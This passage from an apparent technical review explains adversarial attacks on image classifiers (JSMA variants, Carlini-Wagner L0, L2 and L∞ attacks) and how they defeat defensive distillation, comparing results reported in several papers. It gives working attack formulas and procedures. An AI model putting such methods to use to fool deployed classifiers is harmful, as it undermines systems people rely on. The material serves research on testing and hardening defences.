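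Using the probabilities F in place of Z simplifies the search for the best pair. Probabilities always add up to 1, so if a pair of pixels raises the target's probability by some amount, it lowers the combined probability of the other classes by the same amount. β is therefore always −α, the second test is redundant, and the score is α². The best pair is then the two pixels with the largest derivatives of the target's probability, which a program can find by sorting the pixels, without trying any pairs.

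In the four-pixel example, those derivatives are 0.134 for A, 0.125 for B, 0.067 for C and −0.022 for D. JSMA-F would also choose A and B, but each qualifies alone. B slightly lowers the target's logit but still raises its probability, because it lowers the leading class's logit far more. By this algebra, the computation needed to search pairs should rule out only JSMA-Z on large photographs, but Carlini and Wagner report that both versions fail on ImageNet.

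JSMA-Z can reject useful pixels because it gives equal weight to the logits of all the non-target classes, a problem JSMA-F avoids. In Carlini and Wagner's example, changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. JSMA-Z rejects that pixel, even though the least likely class is so unlikely that its logit could rise by 15 without affecting the prediction.

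To compare the two, Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 test images without limiting how many pixels could change. The table shows the average number of pixels changed in successful attacks.

| Version | MNIST, easiest target | MNIST, random target | MNIST, hardest target | CIFAR-10, random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA-Z | 20 | 56 | 180 | 58 |
| JSMA-F | 17 | 45 | 100 | 110 |

JSMA-F changes fewer pixels than JSMA-Z on MNIST, contrary to what the original paper suggests, but nearly twice as many on CIFAR-10, so neither version is better in general. On the hardest targets, JSMA-Z changes an average of 180 pixels. The original budget allowed only 112, so many of those attacks would have counted as failures under that budget.

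### What happens on a distilled network

The choice becomes decisive after defensive distillation, a training method that produces very large logits. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute values of the ten logits averaged 5.8 for an ordinary MNIST network and 482 for a distilled one.

Suppose distillation turned logits of 5, 2 and 0 into 500, 200 and 0. The probability of the second class would fall from 0.047 to about 10⁻¹³⁰. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent a positive number that small, so it rounds both the probability and the derivatives to zero. JSMA-F then has nothing to rank and stops, even though the network may be just as easy to fool as before.

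JSMA-Z uses the logits instead of the softmax output, so this problem cannot arise. Sources disagree on whether it defeats defensive distillation. Carlini and Wagner report that it fails, as did every other earlier attack they tried. They argue that distillation amplifies small changes in the logits of classes that have no real chance of being predicted, so much that the attack rejects useful pixels.

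Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, found the opposite. On an MNIST network distilled at the same strength, the softmax version succeeded on 0.1% of the images and the logit version on 100%, with an average of 37 changed pixels. They set no limit on the number of changed pixels and counted only the easiest target for each image. These choices help the attack but don't obviously explain the disagreement with Carlini and Wagner, who also accepted changes of any size and looked at easiest targets.

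The formula gives some support to Wiyatno and Xu. If all the logits become 100 times larger, so do α and β, and every pair's score is multiplied by 10,000. The ranking stays the same, so JSMA-Z would pick the same pixels. Carlini and Wagner's explanation therefore works only if distillation also changes the logits relative to one another. It may well do so, but neither paper measures this. A difference between the two implementations could also be responsible.

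JSMA-F's failure on a distilled network is evidence about rounding more than about robustness. Carlini and Wagner report that the inventors of defensive distillation confirmed using JSMA-F to test the defense.

### Non-targeted and maximal variants

Wiyatno and Xu removed the need to choose a target. Their non-targeted version selects pixels that lower the output for the correct digit and raise the others, and it stops when the classifier gives any wrong answer. In each round, their maximal version, M-JSMA, scores every pair of pixels for every class, considers both brightening and darkening, and makes the highest-scoring change. It also records whether it brightened or darkened each pixel so that it doesn't alternate between the two.

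Wiyatno and Xu's papers differ on how much this helps. Their 2018 paper includes results for an MNIST network distilled so mildly that it behaved like an ordinary one. On that network, brightening attacks based on probabilities changed 17.9 pixels on average with the easiest target and 18.8 without a target, while M-JSMA changed 14.1. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review they wrote with two colleagues a year later, gives 34.8, 17.6 and 14.9 for an ordinary network. The non-targeted and M-JSMA results are close to the earlier ones, but the targeted attack changes about twice as many pixels, even though the review says it also counts only the easiest target.

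The earlier figure is more plausible, because Carlini and Wagner independently got 17 pixels for the easiest target with the same version of the attack. If it is correct, dropping the target saves no pixels compared with using the easiest target, but the attacker runs the attack only once, rather than nine times to find that target. M-JSMA also saves around three or four pixels, but its search takes longer in each round.

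Both papers also question turning pixels fully white. When Wiyatno and Xu changed each pixel in steps of 0.1, up to a total of 0.5, M-JSMA changed an average of 31.5 pixels instead of 14.9, but the average L2 distance fell from 3.04 to 1.71. The success rate fell from 100% to 98.2%. They thought the digits altered in smaller steps looked more like the originals, but did not test this on people.

### Weighting the classes by their probability

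A later variant repairs the blind spot of JSMA-Z directly. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, start from the derivative of the logarithm of the target's probability:

∂ log F(x)ₜ/∂xᵢ = (1 − F(x)ₜ) · ∂Z(x)ₜ/∂xᵢ − Σⱼ≠ₜ F(x)ⱼ · ∂Z(x)ⱼ/∂xᵢ.

The last sum weights each class by its current probability. Weighted JSMA (WJSMA) uses the same weights in the saliency map, multiplying each derivative in β by F(x)ⱼ. If the least likely class has a probability of 0.0001, a rise of 15 in its logit adds only 0.0015 to β, and the attack can use the pixel that JSMA-Z rejected.

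Taylor JSMA (TJSMA) also multiplies each pixel's derivatives by 1 − xᵢ, the amount the pixel can still increase before it is white. A pixel at 0.9 can have only a tenth of the effect that its derivative predicts for an increase of 1, and the original attack does not account for this limit.

Combey and colleagues tested all three attacks on a LeNet-style network with the original budget of 14.5%. They targeted all nine wrong classes for each of the 9,949 test digits that the network classified correctly.

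| Attack | Success rate | Average pixels changed when successful |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.63 |
| WJSMA | 96.98% | 38.10 |
| TJSMA | 98.68% | 35.50 |

The extra multiplications in WJSMA and TJSMA add almost no computation, and both attacks need fewer rounds than JSMA. When each attack ran on one image at a time, WJSMA was 1.28 times as fast as JSMA, and TJSMA was 1.41 times as fast.

The 87.34% for plain JSMA is almost ten points below the original result. Combey and colleagues attribute this to their network, which they trained to 99.98% accuracy on the training images, compared with 98.93% in the original paper. When they trained a second, slightly less accurate network and attacked it with 1,000 test images, JSMA's success rate rose to 96.7%, and the other two exceeded 99.5%. The difference in training changed JSMA's success rate by about as much as the weighting did, even with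 the same kind of network and the same budget, so a JSMA success rate is hard to interpret without details of the network.

Adversarial training makes these attacks harder but doesn't stop them. Combey and colleagues added 20,000 JSMA images to the training set and attacked the resulting network. JSMA's success rate fell to 77.94%, and the attack had to change about ten more pixels per image. TJSMA still succeeded 85.08% of the time.

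WJSMA and TJSMA still search over pairs of pixels, so they are no more practical on large photographs than the original JSMA. Combey and colleagues also concede that Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changes fewer pixels than either, though it takes far longer to run. That attack starts with every pixel and eliminates those it doesn't need to change.

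## How do the Carlini-Wagner attacks find small changes?

Carlini and Wagner built their three attacks to test defensive distillation. On MNIST, that defense had cut JSMA's success rate from about 95% to 0.5%, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary digits. Since rounding alone can stop JSMA-F, this result left open whether the defended network was harder to fool.

### The defence they set out to break

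Distillation began as a way to compress a large network by training a smaller one on its output probabilities. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence by using the same architecture for both networks. The method relies on a softmax with an extra constant T, the temperature:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ / T).

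The ordinary softmax has T = 1, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. Training has four steps:

1. Train a network on the digits with the softmax at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run this network on the training images and record its probabilities for each one.
3. Train a second network on the same images at the same temperature, with the recorded probabilities as labels.
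4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

An ordinary label marks a badly written 7 only as a 7. The recorded probabilities might be 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1, so the second network also learns that this digit resembles a 1. Papernot and colleagues expected training on these probabilities to stop the network from fitting the training images too tightly, so that small changes to an image would affect its output less.

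They ran 900 JSMA attacks at each temperature, aiming 100 test images at all nine wrong digits and allowing up to 112 changed pixels.

| Temperature | JSMA success rate on MNIST |
|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 5 | 24.67% |
| 20 | 1.34% |
| 100 | 0.45% |

Accuracy on unaltered digits was 99.05% with distillation at a temperature of 20 and 99.51% without distillation. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also worked against FGSM.

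The network did look smoother by one measure. On CIFAR-10, the gradients an attacker would use had an average size below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images after distillation at a temperature of 100, compared with only 8 without distillation. But Papernot and colleagues computed these gradients in 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸, so these values may only reflect rounding.

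The large logits come from training at a high temperature. At T = 100, logits of 5, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.342, 0.332 and 0.326, so low loss on a clear digit requires logits about 100 times larger. The defender then sets T back to 1 but keeps the large logits, which causes the rounding problem that stops JSMA-F. L-BFGS fails for the same reason, because its loss is computed from the same probabilities.

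Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first got around this by modifying JSMA slightly. They divided the logits by T before the softmax, which restores usable gradients without changing the order of the classes, and chose one pixel at a time instead of a pair. Against a network distilled at T = 100, the modified attack reached its target for 96.4% of the images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. It did worse on an ordinary network, where it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average, but they had designed the changes for distilled networks and warn that the comparison isn't entirely fair.

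The same division does not make FGSM work, and Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why. The division is also specific to one defence. Their next attacks use the logits directly, so they need no adjustment for the temperature.

### Distance plus a penalty

The L2 attack, CW2, keeps the general form of L-BFGS. For a seed image x and a change δ, it solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

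The function f measures how far the network is from predicting the target, and should be zero or less exactly when it does. The constant c multiplies f, whereas in L-BFGS it multiplies the distance, so its effect is reversed. If c is too low, the label does not change, and if c is too high, the attack may distort the image more than necessary.

Carlini and Wagner define f as a margin between logits:

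f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ ).

The inner part takes the largest logit among all classes other than the target t and subtracts the target's logit. The result is positive when another class has a larger logit than the target and negative when the target's logit is the largest. The outer maximum stops f from falling below −κ, so raising the target's logit more than κ above the next largest doesn't reduce f any further. The logits below are invented and listed in the order true class, target, third class.

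| Logits | Largest other logit minus target's | f with κ = 0 | f with κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4, 3.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3.6, 3.9, 0 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 3, 4.5, 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −1 |

With κ = 0, f is flat once the target class leads, so only the distance term has a gradient. The search then moves the image back towards the seed until the target is about to lose its lead. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, identifies this as the advantage over cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the network grows more confident in the target, even after the label has changed. With κ = 1, the search settles only when the target's logit is at least 1 above the next highest. Carlini and Wagner use κ = 0 except when they want an image to fool a second network.

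### Choosing c

A one-dimensional example shows how c works. Suppose that a change of size d costs d² and that the target trails by 3 − 4d, so the label flips at d = 0.75. The attack minimises

d² + c · max(3 − 4d, 0).

With c = 0.2, the minimum is at d = 0.4, where the target still trails by 1.4, so the attack fails. With any c of at least 0.375, the minimum is at exactly d = 0.75. If the penalty were the two-class cross-entropy loss, log(1 + exp(3 − 4d)), setting c = 3 would put the minimum at about d = 1.12, which is about 50% more than necessary, so cross-entropy needs a more exact value of c.

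On a real network, a large c may still lead gradient descent to a poor solution, even with the margin, because the first steps follow the fastest decrease in f and almost ignore the distance. When Carlini and Wagner tried values of c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded, but with more distortion.

Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to look for the smallest c that works, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. In 70% of cases, the resulting distortion was within 5% of the best they found with any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

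### Keeping every pixel between black and white

The search must also return a valid image. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to keep the pixels between 0 and 1:

- **Projected gradient descent** clips the image after every step, as BIM does. This can work badly with an optimiser that carries part of its earlier steps into the next one, because clipping moves the image away from the point that the optimiser computed.
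- **Clipped gradient descent** lets the variables go out of range and clips them only inside f. A pixel that has reached 1.4 counts as 1, and so does one at 1.3, so f gives no gradient that would bring it back.
- **Change of variables** replaces each pixel with a function that cannot leave the range.

The last of these became part of CW2. The attacker searches over a new variable w, with one entry per pixel, and sets

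x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1).

The hyperbolic tangent always lies between −1 and 1, so x′ᵢ always lies between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives mid-grey, 2 gives 0.982 and −3 gives 0.0025. The full problem is then

minimise ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1)),

with no limits on w, so the attacker can use any standard optimiser.

This substitution is slightly awkward on MNIST because most pixels of a digit are black, and a perfectly black pixel corresponds to w = −∞. Carlini and Wagner avoid the infinity by using a factor just above ½, which stretches the range a little. Pixels close to black or white also respond slowly to changes in wᵢ. The rate of change of x′ᵢ is 2x′ᵢ(1 − x′ᵢ), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but only about 0.02 for a pixel at 0.01.

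### Running the search

The optimiser is Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to set a separate step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found solutions of the same quality, but Adam reached them much sooner.

Gradient descent can still get stuck in a local minimum. To reduce this risk, Carlini and Wagner repeat the search from several random points around the seed image. They draw these points from a ball whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far.

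To save the image, the attacker must finally round each pixel to the nearest of 256 shades, which changes it by up to about 0.002. This has little effect on FGSM at ε = 0.1, but CW2's changes can be so small that rounding undoes them. If that happens, the attacker adjusts one pixel at a time until the attack works again, which never failed in Carlini and Wagner's experiments. Their success rates count only images that still fool the network after rounding.

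Carlini-Wagner attacks take a lot of computation. In their comparison of objective functions, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c per attack and ran Adam for 10,000 steps on each, for a total of 200,000 gradient computations. Most of these steps were a precaution, since Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps 92% of the time.

Software libraries often search much less. The defaults in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* are 5 values of c and 1,000 steps, a fortieth of the work. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* points out that an attacker can save more time by fixing c, though this gives up the main way of keeping the distortion low. Results labeled "CW2" in two papers may therefore come from searches of very different thoroughness. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient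 Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) ranked the attack as the best method for small L2 changes but judged it impractical for adversarial training because of its computation time.

### Seven penalties compared

The logit margin was one of seven candidates for f. Carlini and Wagner tested each candidate with all three ways of handling the pixel limits, on 1,000 random MNIST attacks per combination. The table shows the average distortion of successful attacks on randomly chosen targets, with the success rate in brackets. The printed formula for f₁ has the wrong sign, and the one for f₅ takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, so this section describes the functions in words.

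| Function | Computed from | Change of variables | Clipped descent | Projected descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁: cross-entropy for the target | Probabilities | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| f₂: target's gap to the strongest other class, cut off at zero | Probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| f₃: smoothed version of f₂ | Probabilities | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
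| f₄: how far the target's probability is below 0.5, cut off at zero | Probabilities | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| f₅: a logarithm involving the target's probability | Probabilities | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| f₆: target's gap to the strongest other class, cut off at zero | Logits | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| f₇: smoothed version of f₆ | Logits | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

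CW2 uses the logit margin f₆, with κ added. f₆ did best or nearly best throughout. The tanh substitution did no better than clipping after every step, but it is convenient because it lets the attacker use Adam without handling the pixel limits separately.

Cross-entropy is the worst of the four functions that always work, but Carlini and Wagner's results don't support their claim that it performs worst of all. It reached every target, with about 25% more distortion than f₆ under the change of variables. In contrast, f₂, f₃ and f₄ failed on 26% to 56% of the random targets. Their average distortions can look good only because they leave out the failures. The lowest average in the table, 3.22 for f₂, covers just the 44% of attacks that worked. On the hardest target for each image, with the change of variables, f₂ succeeded 18% of the time and cross-entropy 100%.

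Even the 25% figure may overstate the extra distortion from cross-entropy. The finished CW2 attack averages 1.76 against random targets on MNIST, about half the 3.47 listed in the table for the same function. Carlini and Wagner label the table's values as L2 distortion, but the values may be squared distances, since 1.76² is 3.10. If so, cross-entropy adds closer to 12%.

Carlini and Wagner explain the differences between penalties by measuring the target's logit along the straight line from a seed image to an adversarial example. The logit rises almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, so the target's probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the seed image and steep near the class boundary. A penalty that is linear in the probability, such as f₄, therefore needs an enormous c, about a million on average, to start the search moving. Once the image has moved and the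 curve steepens, the same c makes the penalty far outweigh the distance term.

This explanation is convincing for f₄, but Carlini and Wagner also apply it to cross-entropy, where the algebra doesn't support it. Cross-entropy uses the logarithm of the probability, which turns the flat part of the curve into a nearly straight slope. For logits of 5, 2 and 0 with the second class as the target, the cross-entropy is 3.055, while the smoothed logit margin (before f₇ subtracts a constant) is log(1 + e³) = 3.049. The two functions are almost the same whenever one non-target class has a much larger logit than the others, so they should give almost the same results. The gap between 4.35 and 3.53 may come from how the code computed the probabilities, but the paper does not give enough detail to tell.

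Rounding is a better reason to prefer the margin. If a distilled network's logits are 500, 200 and 0, and the target is the class with logit 200, a program that computes the target's probability first rounds it to zero and cannot take its logarithm. The margin is 300. A program could also avoid the problem by computing the cross-entropy directly from the logits, which gives 300 as well. Carlini and Wagner found that even the old L-BFGS attack works on distilled networks when it uses their function.

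Later researchers have kept the margin for other reasons. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) studies attackers who corrupt some of the outputs that a system combines into one prediction. It uses the margin with PGD because the margin produced stronger attacks than cross-entropy did. The paper attributes the improvement to the margin's focus on the two most likely classes.

### The L0 attack: freezing pixels

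CW0 aims to change as few pixels as possible. Gradient descent cannot minimise that number directly, because a count jumps from one whole number to the next and has no slope. Carlini and Wagner instead let CW2 find a solution that may change any pixel, and then take pixels away:

1. Allow every pixel to change.
2. Run CW2 on the allowed pixels to get a change δ that reaches the target.
3. Compute g, the gradient of f at the altered image.
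4. Estimate how much each pixel contributes by multiplying its gradient gᵢ by its change δᵢ.
5. Freeze the pixel that contributes least at its value in the seed image.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when CW2 can no longer reach the target. The last success is the result.

Suppose CW2 brightens pixel A by 0.6, and f falls by 0.1 for each unit of brightening. A contributes about 0.06. Pixel B brightens by only 0.1, but f falls by 2 per unit, so B contributes 0.2. The attack freezes A, although A changed six times as much. When Carlini and Wagner froze the pixel with the smallest change instead, the attack ended with 1.5 times as many changed pixels. (Their printed rule picks the smallest value of gᵢδᵢ. Since a helpful change makes this product negative, the rule would remove the most useful pixel if taken literally, but their explanation shows that they mean the smallest contribution.)

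Each round starts c at a very low value, such as 0.0001, and doubles it until CW2 succeeds. If c passes a limit such as 10¹⁰, the round counts as a failure. The comments in *l0 attack*, the code for CW0, describe the same two settings, a very small positive starting value and a maximum at which the attack gives up.

An attack that ends with 16 changed pixels, the average for a random target on MNIST, needs 768 rounds if each round freezes one pixel. To save time, each round starts from the previous round's solution, which is usually close to the new one. With this and other shortcuts, CW0 takes about as long on MNIST as CW2 does from a single starting point.

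JSMA starts with an empty set of pixels and adds to it, while CW0 starts with all of them and removes some, as Xu and colleagues also point out. CW0 is greedy too, since it never unfreezes a pixel, but it uses better information. It evaluates a pixel by its contribution to a change that already fools the network, whereas JSMA estimates a pixel's effect from the slopes at an image that the network still classifies correctly. CW0 also recomputes the brightness of the remaining pixels in every round, while JSMA leaves its chosen pixels fully white. Carlini and Wagner claim only that their final set is minimal in the sense that the attack failed when it tried to remove one more pixel, so a different, smaller set may exist.

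Carlini and Wagner also ran all three of their attacks on a black image, trying to make the network classify it as each digit. When Papernot and colleagues tried this with JSMA, they could clearly recognise the target digit in the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5. None of the Carlini-Wagner results looked like its target digit. The black image needed no change to become a 1, because the network already classified it as a 1.

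### The L∞ attack: lowering a cap

The obvious way to adapt CW2 to the L∞ distance is to swap the distance term:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞.

Gradient descent on the L∞ distance works very badly because the distance depends only on the single largest change, so its gradient is zero for every other pixel. Suppose the two largest changes are 0.50 and 0.49, and that f would fall if either pixel changed more. The distance term reduces the first change to, say, 0.48, but doesn't penalize the second, which rises to 0.51. In the next step, the second falls and the first rises. The search can oscillate like this indefinitely and hardly lower the maximum.

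CW∞ replaces the distance with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0).

With τ = 0.45, the changes of 0.50 and 0.49 both incur a penalty, and the search can reduce them together. (Carlini and Wagner print δᵢ without the absolute value, which would leave darkened pixels without a penalty.) τ starts at 1, where it has no effect. Whenever the search finds a solution with all changes below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and searches again from that solution. It stops when a search fails. As in CW0, each search doubles c from a low starting value until it succeeds or c becomes too large.

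The threshold τ starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% each round, reaching about 0.25 after 13 rounds and 0.17 after 17. The average result for a random target on MNIST is 0.16, well below the ε of 0.3 that papers commonly allow for FGSM and BIM. Because τ shrinks in steps, the attack can miss a solution slightly below the last threshold it met.

Carlini and Wagner advise defenders to concentrate on CW2, arguing that a defence that stops it will also stop CW0 and CW∞. This follows for CW0, which runs CW2 in every round. CW∞ uses the same margin function and optimiser as CW2 but measures distance differently, so a defence that stops CW2 can be expected to stop CW∞ but isn't guaranteed to.

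### Back to the distilled networks

All three attacks reached every target on networks distilled at a temperature of 100. The table shows the average distortion for random targets.

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| CW2 (L2) | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CW∞ (L∞) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

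Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no protection. That is fair for MNIST, where the attacks needed about 12% to 25% more distortion than on an undistilled network. On CIFAR-10, CW2 and CW∞ needed nearly twice the distortion they needed without distillation, so it had some effect there. But the changes were still tiny, and no attack failed.

The temperature itself seems to give no protection. Carlini and Wagner attacked MNIST networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, as it had in the original experiments, but the average distance to CW2's adversarial examples had a correlation of only −0.05 with the temperature.

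Xu and colleagues classify distillation as gradient masking, which means a defence that deprives the attacker of useful gradients. Carlini and Wagner conclude from this case that when an attack fails against a new defence, the designer should find out why, because the reason may be superficial and a small change to the attack may make it work.

### High-confidence examples that transfer

Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They attacked an ordinary network and passed the altered images to the distilled one. An image that only just crosses the first network's boundary may well be on the correct side of the second's, so they raised κ to push the images further into the target class.

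With κ = 20, the target's logit must exceed every other logit by 20, which makes the target about 485 million times as probable as any other class. This larger lead generally requires more distortion of the seed image but gives the attack a better chance of transferring to other models.

To test the idea, Carlini and Wagner trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training data. The share of images that transferred rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then stayed close to 100%. When the second network was distilled, transfer was harder, but it still reached 100% at κ = 40.

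How large a given κ is depends on the scale of the network's logits. A distilled network's logits are often around 100 times larger than an ordinary network's, so a lead of 20 on a distilled network is comparable to a lead of 0.2 on an ordinary one. This difference doesn't affect the transfer experiment, because κ there always refers to the ordinary network that Carlini and Wagner attacked.

They recommend this as a second test for any new defence, alongside a direct attack. It works even if the defence blocks gradients completely, because the attacker needs only an undefended network trained for the same task. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a revised version. It attributes the success of such transfer attacks to how readily adversarial examples carry over between models.

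## How do the attacks compare on one digit classifier, and why do papers report different figures?

Xu and colleagues attacked one MNIST network with all four families, starting each attack from the same 100 correctly classified digits. The table gives their results for untargeted FGSM and BIM, and for the other attacks with next-class targets. Confidence is the average probability the network assigned to its predicted class.

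| Attack | Success | Confidence | L∞ | L2 | Pixels changed | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 46% | 93.89% | 0.302 | 5.905 | 56.0% | 0.002 |
| BIM | 91% | 99.62% | 0.302 | 4.758 | 51.3% | 0.01 |
| CW∞ | 100% | 99.99% | 0.251 | 4.091 | 49.1% | 51.2 |
| CW2 | 99% | 99.23% | 0.656 | 2.866 | 44.0% | 0.3 |
| CW0 | 100% | 99.99% | 0.996 | 4.538 | 4.7% | 68.8 |
| JSMA | 71% | 74.52% | 1.000 | 4.328 | 4.7% | 0.8 |

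Xu and colleagues chose settings that produce high-confidence errors where an attack allows it. The network classifies most ordinary digits with over 99% confidence, so a detector could otherwise reject low-confidence answers on confidence alone. They also rounded every pixel to one of 256 shades of grey.

The paper doesn't give ε for this experiment, but the L∞ distance of 0.302 implies that it was 0.3. That limit is 76.5 grey levels, which rounds to 77, and 77/255 is 0.302. FGSM's formula moves every pixel, but only 56% of them changed. Most of the others are probably black pixels with a negative gradient, which clipping returns to black.

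### What the extra computing time pays for

BIM takes five times as long as FGSM but succeeds about twice as often, with a fifth less L2 distortion. It takes only a hundredth of a second per image, so it is the best choice for producing many misread digits quickly when it doesn't matter which wrong digit the network outputs.

CW2 takes 30 times as long as BIM, but its L2 distortion is 40% lower. It also makes the classifier output a chosen digit almost every time, which is harder than producing just any wrong digit. Its largest change to any pixel is more than twice BIM's, because CW2 doesn't specifically limit how much each pixel can change.

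CW∞ lowers the largest change to any pixel from BIM's 0.302 to 0.251 and reaches every target, but takes about 5,000 times as long as BIM. CW0 takes 86 times as long as JSMA and changes the same number of pixels, but it is more reliable. It never fails, and the network assigns almost full confidence to the wrong answer.

These times depend more on the code than on the methods. Carlini and Wagner wrote CW2 to run hundreds of attacks at once on a graphics processor, which made it 10 to 100 times faster, but they did not do this for CW0 or CW∞. They report that CW∞ is about as fast as CW2 run from a single starting point, so parallel computing probably explains most of the gap between 0.3 and 51 seconds. They declined to publish exact times for this reason.

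Reported attack times also vary within one research group. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), an earlier note, gives around two minutes per image for CW0 and CW∞, roughly twice as long as in the later paper.

### The same attacks, looking for the closest image

Carlini and Wagner ran a similar comparison in 2016, but to measure how close to the seed image each attack could get. They therefore set κ to 0 and accepted a success at any distance. They used 1,000 test images and picked the target at random from the nine wrong digits. They ran FGSM and BIM as targeted attacks and searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image.

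The next table lists their averages in the middle column and those of Xu and colleagues on the right. Success rates below 100% are in brackets.

| Attack and distance | Closest image, random target | Confident mistakes, next-class or no target |
|---|---|---|
| CW0, pixels | 16 | 37 |
| JSMA, pixels | 45 (from probabilities) or 56 (from logits) | 37 (71%) |
| CW2, L2 | 1.76 | 2.87 (99%) |
| CW∞, L∞ | 0.16 | 0.25 |
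| BIM, L∞ | 0.19 | 0.30 (91%) |
| FGSM, L∞ | 0.26 (42%) | 0.30 (46%) |

In the middle column, CW∞ needed slightly smaller L∞ changes than BIM, averaging 0.16 against 0.19, and both reached every target. With the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, however, BIM averaged 0.0078 and CW∞ 0.0092, so Carlini and Wagner's claim to find closer adversarial examples than earlier attacks in every case isn't quite right. FGSM's average of 0.26 understates CW∞'s advantage over it, because that average covers only the 42% of attacks that worked and excludes those that failed at every ε.

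FGSM's success rates of 42% and 46% measure different things. The 42% is the share of images that the classifier labelled as one chosen digit at any ε, while the 46% is the share it labelled as any wrong digit at an ε of 0.3.

BIM's figures differ for similar reasons. Carlini and Wagner raised ε as far as necessary and used steps of 1/256, so a pixel needed at least 49 steps to move by 0.19. Xu and colleagues kept ε at 0.3, and their BIM took only five times as long as a single FGSM step, which suggests they used far fewer steps. Either difference could explain why 9% of their attacks failed.

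### Why JSMA and CW0 tie in one study but not the other

CW0 changes about a third as many pixels as JSMA in the first study and the same number in the second, to the precision given. Differences in attack code or network design are unlikely to explain this. Both teams used the CleverHans version of JSMA and Carlini and Wagner's own code for CW0, and the networks were similar because Xu and colleagues took their seven-layer design from Carlini's published code.

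That leaves two changes to explain: JSMA's average fell from 45 or more pixels to 37, and CW0's rose from 16 to 37.

A limit on how many pixels JSMA could change would explain its fall. Without a limit, JSMA reached every random target in Carlini and Wagner's test. In the later study it failed on 29 of 100 images, so it probably had a limit, although the paper doesn't report one. If the average covers only successful attacks, such a limit excludes the images that need the most pixels changed.

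The average probably covers only successes. If it included the 29 failures, and each of them used the full budget of 112 pixels from the original JSMA experiments, the 71 successes would have needed only about 6 pixels each. That is hard to believe, because CW0 needed 16 for barely successful attacks.

The two studies would agree if the 29 failures had needed about 65 pixels each, for an overall average of 45, or about 103 each, for an average of 56. Both figures are plausible for the harder images, so a pixel budget and averaging only over successes could account for the whole difference. This isn't proof, since the images and targets also differ.

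Neither cause can explain the rise for CW0, which succeeded on every image in both studies. The likely cause is κ. With κ at 0, the target barely leads, so the network's confidence should be around 50% or lower. A confidence of 99.99% requires a lead of at least

ln(0.9999 / 0.0001) ≈ 9.2

between the two largest logits. Xu and colleagues do not print their κ either, but they must have raised it well above 0 or forced a similar lead in some other way.

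Among the Carlini-Wagner attacks, average distortion rose by 63% for CW2 and 57% for CW∞, while CW0's pixel count rose by 130%. CW0 probably had the largest increase because the pixels it changes are often already close to black or white, so a larger lead requires changing more pixels. CW2 and CW∞ can instead push the same pixels further.

JSMA has no κ. It stops as soon as the network predicts the target, and its average confidence was only 74.52%. The tie at 37 pixels therefore compares high-confidence CW0 images with lower-confidence JSMA images, and it excludes JSMA's hardest cases. Carlini and Wagner's threefold difference is a better measure of which attack needs fewer pixels to change the label.

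### The same ε on different networks

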